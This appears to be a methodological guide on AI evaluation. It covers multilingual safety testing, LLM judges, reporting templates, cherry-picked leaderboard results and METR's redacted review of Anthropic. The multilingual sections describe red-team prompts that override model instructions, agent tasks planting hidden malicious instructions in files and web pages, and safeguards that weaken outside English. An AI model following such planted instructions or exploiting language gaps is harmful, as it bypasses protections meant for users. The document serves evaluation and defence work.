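The last step matters because an average can hide a failure. Suppose the chatbot answers 92% of questions correctly in English, 85% in Polish, 78% in Arabic and 60% in Somali. Its average, weighted by the number of enquiries in each language, is 90.3%. This meets the agency's 90% requirement even though the chatbot scores below 90% in three of the four languages.

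The agency also shouldn't divide its questions among languages in proportion to enquiries, because only eight of 200 questions would then be in Arabic and four in Somali. Even with 100 Arabic questions and a score of 78%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

### Cultural assumptions in test questions

Even a perfect translation keeps the topics of the original test. *Global MMLU* (Singh et al., 2024) extended the knowledge benchmark MMLU to 42 languages. Annotators examined 2,850 of the original questions, 50 from each subject, and found that 28% required knowledge tied to a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A model with excellent Telugu could therefore lose points on a Telugu version by getting facts about the United States wrong. Models also ranked differently on the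 culturally sensitive questions than on the rest.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reports that later benchmarks for African languages face the same difficulty. AfroBench covers 64 African languages, more than any earlier benchmark, but adapts many of its tasks from English datasets, so a low score may reflect a weakness in the model or a flaw in the adaptation. IrokoBench uses human translations of its tasks into 17 languages, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

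Some recent work starts from local needs instead. In 2025, Kenyan researchers criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on Western clinical assumptions. They proposed a test based on clinical guidelines but did not run it. The same year, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for a joint test. In a challenge organised by Singapore, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get AI models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and succeeded over 1,000 times. The Frontier Model Forum recommends having native speakers write test items from scratch, because translation can miss harms that have no English counterpart.

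Scores are harder to compare across languages when each test is written locally. If a Kiswahili test and a Korean test contain different questions, a gap between their scores may only mean that one test is harder. An evaluator who needs both local relevance and comparability can translate a core set of questions into every language, add locally written questions for each, and report the two sets of results separately.

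Contamination of a benchmark can also carry over to its translations. A model that saw the English questions and answers in training may have an advantage on the translated versions, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this leakage is harder to detect than leakage in English.

### The Network's second joint exercise

The Network tried large-scale multilingual testing in its second joint exercise, which Singapore's institute led. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts from existing English datasets, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.

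The full English set contained 699 prompts in five harm categories: 251 attempts to override a model's instructions, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to test whether the models refused too often. The Cantonese and Farsi sets contained only some of these prompts.

A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People then marked the replies, and their verdicts took precedence over the model's. On average, they accepted 85.1% of replies from one model and 73.7% from the other. The report calls the models A and B without revealing which is which. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English but stayed within about 10–15% of it.

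The models did worst on the adversarial prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, people judged only about half of at least one model's replies to these prompts acceptable. The average acceptance rate also depended heavily on the mix of attacks. In French, for example, both models gave acceptable replies to over 90% of one kind of attack but only 20% of another.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptance rate was about 8% below that of the best other language for Model A and 14% below for Model B. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language.

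A reply can also pass a safety test because the model didn't understand the prompt. One French prompt told the model to avoid technical topics such as space travel and then asked it to decode a sentence about the first crewed Moon landing. The model decoded it wrongly, as a question about the world's largest country, and so never broke the rule. In Farsi and Telugu, some replies made no sense at all. Vij and colleagues recommend separate labels for such replies, since an evaluator who counts them as safe will overestimate how well the safeguards work in the languages where the model is weakest.

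The scores are out of date because both models date from 2024. They also come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators (Farsi had one). The exercise is more useful as evidence about how to run such tests.

### Where the LLM judge went wrong

The judge and the human markers disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In each of the other four languages, they disagreed on 5% or less. The French team separately reports 97% agreement on whether replies were acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with the 8.3% disagreement rate unless that rate also counts disagreements about refusals.

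Most often, the judge accepted a reply that opened with a warning and went on to give harmful help. Japan's institute published enough detail to show the effect on 400 of the Japanese prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| How many of those the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptance rate according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptance rate according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

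The judge never rejected a reply that people accepted. Japan's institute considers this promising for a screening tool, but the judge missed about half of Model 1's bad replies and almost two-thirds of Model 2's. An evaluator could trust its rejections but would still have to check the replies it passed. The judge's ratings also reduced the gap between the models from 12.8 points to 7.5.

Some of the judge's mistakes came from differences between English and Farsi refusals. English refusals tend to begin "I cannot", while Farsi refusals often explain the problem before declining, or offer a legal alternative without saying no. The judge recognised Farsi refusals only when they came at the start of the reply. It also judged two versions of one story differently. The hero, who defended his town with illegal ammunition, was a gunslinger called Caleb in the English version and had an Afghan name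 in the Farsi one. The judge criticised the Farsi version for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons.

The human marks are also imperfect. The annotators could see which model had written each reply and what the judge had decided. They also seem to have treated warnings inconsistently. The Cantonese annotator accepted a reply that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure because the guidelines allowed such replies if they carried a warning. The annotator found this rule questionable. Other annotators rejected replies that gave harmful details after a warning. Some of the difference between languages may therefore come from the marking.

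### Questions that lost their meaning in Cantonese

Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese test, using Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters and adapting names and legal terms to Hong Kong. A native speaker had to correct the machine translations heavily because they kept drifting into Mandarin.

The institute then assessed the replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts useless. One was meant to test whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in the poem expired at the end of 2015, 50 years after the year Eliot died. Helping the user therefore broke no Canadian law and no longer showed a weak safeguard.

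The prompt would have failed even with a flawless translation. An evaluator has to choose a place as well as a language, and apply that choice to the prompts, the reference answers and the marking guide. The agency's task is easier because the same benefits rules apply to all its claimants, whatever language they use.

The Cantonese results had another problem. Neither model officially supported the language, so both often replied in a different one. One model replied entirely in English to 50% of the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to 42%. The other used Mandarin for 43% and a mixture of Mandarin and Cantonese for 42%. A reply that counted as safe might therefore be useless to a claimant who reads only Cantonese. The agency should record the language of each reply and count a correct answer as a failure if it's in a language the claimant can't read.

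### What changed when the models became agents

In its third exercise, published in July 2025, the Network moved from chat to agents that could use tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a strand about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, separate from the cybersecurity strand. That strand added Hindi and left out Cantonese and Malay. The participants used two judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet.

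Each language had 156 tasks of three kinds. In some, the user asked for something harmful and the agent had to refuse. In others, an ordinary request led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions, which it had to ignore. The rest were ordinary requests with a trap, such as an instruction to email someone when two contacts had the same name. The agent passed these if it asked which contact the user meant, or otherwise completed the task without causing harm.

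The participants had to translate about 1,000 tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the tool's data, the agent would search for a customer who was not in the data. The teams agreed to follow each language's coding conventions, translating a tool's name only where programmers would do so. They reviewed the translations by hand but could not test every tool, and some still failed.

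The larger, closed model passed an average of 46% of tasks across the languages, and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, not counting the effect of bad translations, so small differences between languages mean little.

These pass rates are far below those of the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder for agents. The comparison is weak because the models, tasks and scoring all changed. An agent could also fail an ordinary task by using a tool incorrectly, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the ordinary tasks. A score that combines incompetence with unsafe behaviour can't show which is worse in Telugu, so the report recommends separate pass rates for each kind of task.

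The judges did worse with agents too. One disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human markers.

Some of these errors were avoidable. The evaluators already knew which tasks were malicious, but the judges had to work this out for themselves, and in one case they classed a transfer from stolen accounts as harmless. France's institute wrote an alternative prompt that asked the judge only what the agent had done, and tried it in one complete run as a proof of concept.

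### Current models and the New Delhi commitments

Newer models may have smaller gaps between languages, but there is little public evidence about serious misuse. The Frontier Model Forum reported in July 2026 that tests of advanced cyber and CBRN capabilities were still mostly in English. It cited emerging evidence that safeguards weaken in other languages, and said nobody knows whether the problem is in the models, the filters around them, or both. Evaluators could find out by testing the model and the finished product separately.

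Testing a model only in English can also make it seem less capable than it is, if the knowledge it needs exists mainly in another language.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies made voluntary pledges to improve evaluations across languages, cultures and local uses, and to publish anonymised data on how people use AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7.

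In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the requirement for multilingual evaluations clear but nonbinding, and credit it to years of research and advocacy. A buyer could use this pledge to ask a signatory for its scores in particular languages and for the checks it made on its judges.

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind one of the datasets in the second exercise, is working on a shared test. Its *Expanding AILuminate* describes research on extending its safety benchmark to images and to more languages and cultures. The Frontier Model Forum lists Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese as planned additions to English, French and Chinese.

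### Who controls a joint test

Wider participation does not by itself let a country run its own tests. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority (the power to decide what to test and how to score it) from infrastructure authority (control of the computers, model access, data and money a test needs). They coded the published roles of the Network's ten members in all three joint exercises and examined 12 African evaluation projects.

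Kenya is their main example. In the second exercise, its institute marked the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, it also contributed the ten fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the marking guide and the framework for analysis. The reports don't record Kenya running a model in any exercise or having a right to repeat the tests later. Four institutes besides those leading the third exercise helped substantially with its design, and of these, only Kenya's did not run models.

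National income doesn't fully explain this. Canada, much like Kenya, is recorded as translating, marking and analysing results, but not as running models. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents can't show whether either country wanted a larger role, or whether the reports left out some of their work.

Running everything in one place also makes languages easier to compare. If each country had run its own language in the later exercises, software differences like those in the first exercise would have been mixed up with differences between languages.

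But central control makes some faults harder to correct. In the third exercise, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's markers could see the errors in Kiswahili, but scoring used the lead institute's tools. No Indian institute supported the work in Telugu and Hindi, because India isn't a member of the Network. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the errors.

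They propose that each participant lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models and the right to publish and reuse the tests. A joint exercise could meet most of these conditions and still keep its results comparable if one institute ran the common test and then gave every participant the means to rerun the test in its own language.

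Among the African projects, those that controlled the design but depended on others for infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Two projects that controlled both, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, were highly independent. SAfriSenti used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers to label the data, so independence does not always require a large computing budget, but it does require lasting funding. All 12 projects depended on grants, credits or other temporary resources, while a safety institute has to test new models every year.

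### Choosing which languages to cover

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20. Testing in even four is expensive for the agency, because having two markers score 200 answers in each language means 1,600 marks for every run of every model. It may also be hard to find someone who both reads Somali and knows the benefits rules.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a tiered approach in which evaluators test a few priority languages in full, give more languages a basic test, and hold the rest to a minimum standard of safety. AfroBench instead lowers costs with a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, that other teams can afford to run.

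INESIA's advice on limited resources, as UK AISI summarises it, is that evaluators should ask which results would change the next step and start with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. The agency could therefore begin with 40 questions in each of the three other languages. If the chatbot gets 20 right in Somali, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%, so the agency can already conclude that the chatbot falls short of 90%. If it gets 37 right in Polish, the interval runs from about 80% to 97%, so the agency needs more questions before it can decide.

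The number of speakers is a reasonable guide to which languages to include in a test of everyday service, but a poor one for a test of safeguards, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that almost none of the product's users speak. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends covering more languages in adversarial tests. Machine translation can help evaluators search many languages for weaknesses, as long as native speakers check the findings.

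A language's share of enquiries can also be a poor guide to how much testing it needs. Somali speakers send only 2% of the agency's enquiries, but they may have fewer other ways to check a deadline the chatbot gets wrong. If the agency can't afford to test the chatbot properly in Somali, it can send those enquiries to a caseworker with an interpreter.

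## Reporting methods and results so that others can check them

The agency's auditor can read the stored answers and marking sheets, but other agencies thinking of buying the same chatbot have only the published report. They can check its claims only if it includes enough detail.

### What goes into the report

The agency might report its English test of model A like this, with invented details:

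| Part | What the agency writes | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether model A may answer the public's questions. It needed 90% correct answers and at most 2% costly ones. The test did not cover appeals. | Whether someone is citing the result for a use that nobody tested |
| Model version | `model-a-2026-09-14` on the developer's own service, 12 October 2026, safeguards on | Whether the score applies to the version on sale now |
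| Test | 200 random questions from a year of enquiries, 50 of them published with reference answers | Whether the questions resemble the reader's own |
| Elicitation | Prompt version 7, medium effort, one attempt. Staff tried six earlier prompts on separate questions. | Whether another setup might do better |
| Scoring | Two caseworkers marked each answer with a published guide and disagreed on 9 of the 200 | How much the score depends on the markers |
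| Results | 88%, 87% and 88.5% in three runs, with a 95% margin of 4.5 points on the first. Costly errors: 1.5%, with an interval from 0.5% to 4.3%. | How firmly the result supports the decision |
| Faults found | Three requests timed out and succeeded on the second try | Whether faults could have moved the score |
| Limits | Single questions in tidied wording, no long conversations | Where the result may not hold |
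| Funding and access | The agency paid. The supplier gave free credits and saw a draft, but had no right to change it. | Who had a reason to want a particular result |

This is much shorter than the internal record of the run, which the agency keeps for its auditor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) proposes also reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, including the resources available and any independent review. In its July 2026 post, the Canadian AI Safety Institute likewise says evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer.

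The agency could also publish a file that lists, by question number, whether the model was right in each run, without revealing any of the private questions. ISED, which hosts the Canadian post, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100 and have overlapping confidence intervals. If such a file were available for both models on the same questions, a reader could make a paired comparison instead of comparing the intervals.

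### A separate entry for each evaluation

Suppose caseworkers marked the agency's English answers and an LLM judge marked the Polish ones. If the report described its methods only in a single paragraph at the front, readers would have to guess which scores came from which markers. The Network's members agreed on separate descriptions, which avoid this problem.

Evaluations that share a name can differ. OpenAI's report on its model o3 gives a score on ProtocolQA, a public test about laboratory procedures, but the company had replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. A reader who missed the change could compare the score with published results from the easier version. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue that reports should document such changes. They also want each report to state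 which safeguards were on during the test.

### Three templates

In August 2025, after consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 questions fall into six groups. Some questions are alternatives, such as the set for human markers and the set for LLM judges. Developers answer the first five groups for every evaluation, but they can answer the sixth, on interpretation, once for all the evaluations together, because a conclusion about risk usually draws on several tests.

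Besides their methods, developers following STREAM state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would prove their conclusions wrong, whether there was notable disagreement over the interpretation, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion if its developer describes it fully.

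In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (November 2025) propose a short summary of one general-purpose model. They reviewed 68 papers and sorted the problems they found into three groups: reports that others can't reproduce, reports that readers can't find or understand, and reports that offer no way to hold the developer to account. To address the last problem, they recommend, among other things, a published procedure for challenging a result, with a named team that has to respond.

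For *EVALUATION CARDS* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues built software that collects published results, shows readers what is missing, and traces each score to its source. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark.

| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of each report | One dangerous-capability evaluation | One model across many benchmarks | One published result, linked to its model and benchmark |
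| Who fills it in | The developer or evaluator | The developer | Mostly software, from existing sources |
| Main contents | Threat, test, elicitation, scores, human baseline, interpretation | Input and output types, languages, benchmarks, metrics, prompting, safety tests, outside assessments | Settings, documentation, who reported the result, whether it is comparable with others |
| Uncertainty | Error estimates and number of runs | No column for it in the example cards | Flags gaps above 5% between reports, without allowing for sampling error |
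| Gaps | Reviewers can count them against the report | Marked "N.A" | Shown to the reader, with no grade or penalty |

A developer choosing among these reporting formats should start with the claim they want to support. STREAM suits a claim that a model is safe to release because it connects each result to a threat and a conclusion. An EvalCard gives a buyer a quick overview, but without margins of error it is a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar scores.

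### What published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues applied their software to results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined, 96.5% were reported without at least one of the settings they consider the minimum for a rerun. The limit on reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, no result included the plan or the limits for the run.

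For the 180 model-benchmark pairs where both the developer and a third party had reported results, developers had filled in an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for third parties.

Reuel and colleagues also scored the documentation of each benchmark against 28 fields, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of them. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because their software takes much of its information from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry. The software had therefore probably not collected the median benchmark's documentation, which may still exist. Some of the missing settings may similarly be in papers that the software did not read.

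Independent checks are rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations reported the same metric, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. On a short benchmark, chance alone could produce a gap of that size, but readers can't rule out a difference in method when nearly everyone leaves out their evaluation settings.

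Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for individual models using what the developers had published. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages and 11 capability results, but it gives no metric for six of those results and includes no safety evaluation or outside assessment. The card for a small OLMo-2 model gives a metric for all nine capability results but not for its one safety score, 80.6, so a reader can't tell what the score measures.

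### Fixed or flexible templates

McCaslin and colleagues argue for a common reporting standard partly because developers write their reports in a hurry. Several internal teams and outside evaluators may contribute under a commercial deadline, and with a fixed list, they know what is essential. Omissions also become easier to see, because readers notice when the line for the human baseline is blank, whereas few would notice that a free-form report had left it out. Medical journals adopted the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials for a similar reason.

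ISED objects that a rigid template can encourage gaming or hold back new methods. Developers may learn to give the least informative answer that satisfies each line, and a form designed for multiple-choice tests is a poor fit for a week-long agent test. Reuel and colleagues add that people have rarely adopted long forms, because filling them in duplicates work, so their own standard accepts partial answers.

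The audit figures are evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure alone. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark. But required questions can allow different kinds of answer. Under STREAM, for example, a developer without a human baseline can explain why one would be unsuitable and offer another comparison. A short compulsory list that accepts "not applicable" with a reason would keep most of the benefit of a fixed template and leave room for new kinds of test. It would not stop evasive answers, which only a reader who knows the subject can spot.

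### Reporting only the best result

Even a complete report of one result can mislead if the developer obtained many and chose which to publish. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. They cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous replies. The study found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4.

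Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good, and that the site measures each with an independent standard error of 3 points. Some will score too high by luck and others too low. The highest of 27 random errors is, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the best score will be too high by about

$$2.0 \times 3 = 6 \text{ points}$$

The effect grows quickly at first and then more slowly:

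| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 27 | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

A rival that tested just one equally good model would appear 6 points behind. Publishing the usual 95% margin of error, 5.9 points here, wouldn't solve the problem, because the whole interval lies above the true ability about half the time for the best of 27 variants, compared with 2.5% of the time for a single variant.

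Real variants differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. To find out how much, the developer can test the chosen variant again on fresh votes or questions, then publish only the new score. If it can't do this, it should at least report how many variants it tried.

The effects of other kinds of selection are harder to calculate. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that compare a new model with outdated scores from competitors. Such a comparison can mislead readers even if every number in it is correct.

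### Reasons to withhold details

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to leave out details that a reader would need to check the results. For example, publishing a set of questions and answers about making a weapon could help someone make one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests adds that a report can do harm just by drawing attention to a way of misusing AI. It proposes three tiers of disclosure, with different information for different audiences.

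Contamination is another reason to withhold test items. ISED points out that holding back a small part of a test set may not be enough, because developers can use the published items to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

Although ISED favours openness by default, it has evaluators adjust the detail to the audience:

- The public gets the purpose, the methods and the results, but nothing that would help an attacker.
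- Trusted bodies, such as governments and other institutes, can receive sensitive material under controls.
- The developer may need full details of a weakness in order to repair it.

When evaluators withhold a dataset, ISED calls for them to explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps to give invented examples. Readers can then judge the test's quality without seeing dangerous questions.

ISED's list of what to withhold doesn't include trade secrets, but developers do cite them as a reason for withholding information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

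### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested this arrangement. Over eleven weeks, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

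Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, for the stated purpose of not helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

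| Finding | Estimate | What readers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 | How far the result depends on METR's choices. Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. |
| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR | Only the part that rests on benchmark scores |
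| Share of the speed-up due to AI | Perhaps 80%, a subjective judgement | Very little |

The benchmark estimate is the easiest to examine, but its interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty add further uncertainty. Readers could see that unreleased models affect the trend but couldn't test those models to confirm the scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might keep progress from accelerating further. A forecast for the next year depends heavily on that analysis.

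The public part was still useful. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, compared the published findings with Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to the research. She concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Readers could check her conclusion against the same two documents.

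Assessments can be published with less redaction than this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The November assessment, though, dealt with how Anthropic trains its models, and much of the evidence could benefit a competitor.

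### What a trusted third party adds

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers who leave sensitive details out of a report give them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. The public then learns whether the independent body found that the evidence supported the developer's claim.

A reviewer with the full text can also catch a misleading summary. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same risk report. According to Brinsa, the private estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic added that a factor above 2 was plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public wording did not show how close the estimate was to 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have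 been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Reviewers given access can still reach an unfavourable verdict. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions.

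Even so, a third party's statement is a weaker check than published evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous about the pace of progress. Readers therefore had to trust how METR weighed the evidence as well as its word that the evidence existed. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

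Cotra had raised a broader objection in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). An auditor can verify a claim if there are settled methods, but none exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Researchers have to develop these methods by criticising each other's evidence, which they can't do if only one team has seen it. Her argument applies less to routine tests. An auditor who confirms privately that a benchmark has 200 sound questions is using methods that other people already understand.

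On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

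Byrne (2026), replying the same day under the same title, accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercial secrets but asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argues that protecting information from competitors does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private. With a copy, the committee could have a second group of specialists examine the evidence and see whether they reach METR's conclusions.

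## Writing the main findings for non-specialists

Most people who act on an evaluation read only a summary or a news story about it. The minister in charge of the benefits agency may have ten minutes to decide whether to approve the chatbot. Other agencies will consider buying it, journalists will write about it, and claimants will decide whether to believe its answers. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and other American civil society groups, notes that housing authorities, benefits agencies and courts already use AI models. It asks NIST to involve legal and compliance teams in planning evaluations, so those teams will have to understand the results too.

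Non-specialists need to know what the evaluators tested, what they found, how sure they are, and which conclusions the result doesn't support. Evaluators easily forget the last of these because they know their test's limits so well that they don't think to write them down.

### Three sentences for a minister

The agency's technical result for model A might look like this:

> The snapshot of 14 September 2026, run at medium effort with one attempt, was correct in 88.0% of 200 cases (95% margin ±4.5 points) and made costly errors in 1.5% (95% interval 0.5–4.3%).

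For the minister, the agency could write:

> In October 2026, the agency gave the chatbot 200 questions that members of the public had asked in English, and caseworkers judged 176 of its answers (88%) correct. On similar questions it would very likely get between 83% and 93% right, so the test does not show that it meets the agency's 90% requirement. The test also does not show that it stays within the agency's 2% limit on answers that would cost a claimant money. Staff had tidied the wording of the questions, and the test did not cover appeals or long conversations, so the chatbot may do worse in real use.

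The first sentence gives a count as well as a percentage, so the minister can see what the 88% is a percentage of. It refers to the chatbot because that is what the minister has to approve. The snapshot and the effort setting stay in the full report, where another evaluator will need them.

The second sentence compares the result with the agency's requirement, since few ministers would know whether 88% is good. The range is in whole numbers because decimals would suggest more precision than 200 questions can provide. "Does not show that the chatbot meets" is more accurate than "shows that the chatbot fails", because the range includes 90%. The sentence leaves out the 1.5% rate of costly errors because a minister who saw it next to a limit of 2% would conclude that the chatbot had passed, although the true rate could be over 4%.

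The third sentence mentions only the gaps that a reader is likely to overlook and that could change the decision.

### How people read words, percentages and ranges

The summary puts numbers next to "very likely" because people disagree about what such words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which people in 24 countries read sentences from the panel's reports and said what probabilities they conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the sentences also included the numerical ranges, the answers were closer to the official definitions.

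Readers can also misunderstand a percentage by mistaking what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on three out of ten days with this forecast, but a majority chose that meaning only in New York. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the explanation that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.

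Evaluators can probably give a range without losing much of their readers' trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of numbers.

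These studies support stating what each percentage is a percentage of, putting numbers beside words such as "likely", and publishing the range. They were about weather, climate and public statistics, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries of AI tests. They also measured understanding and trust, not whether people made better decisions.

### A "hallucination rate" of 59%

AI researchers say that a model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, a "hallucination rate" of 59%. Many readers would assume that 59% of its answers were false. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which describes the benchmark of factual questions behind the figure, is different:

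$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The formula leaves out correct answers. It gives the share of the remaining questions on which the model guessed wrongly instead of giving a partial answer or admitting that it did not know.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400, which is 24% of all the questions. If it declines the remaining 164, it has given 836 answers, of which 28% are wrong. The same rate can go with very different numbers of errors:

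| Correct answers out of 1,000 | Wrong answers at a rate of 59% | Wrong as a share of all questions | Wrong as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 472 | 47% | 70% |
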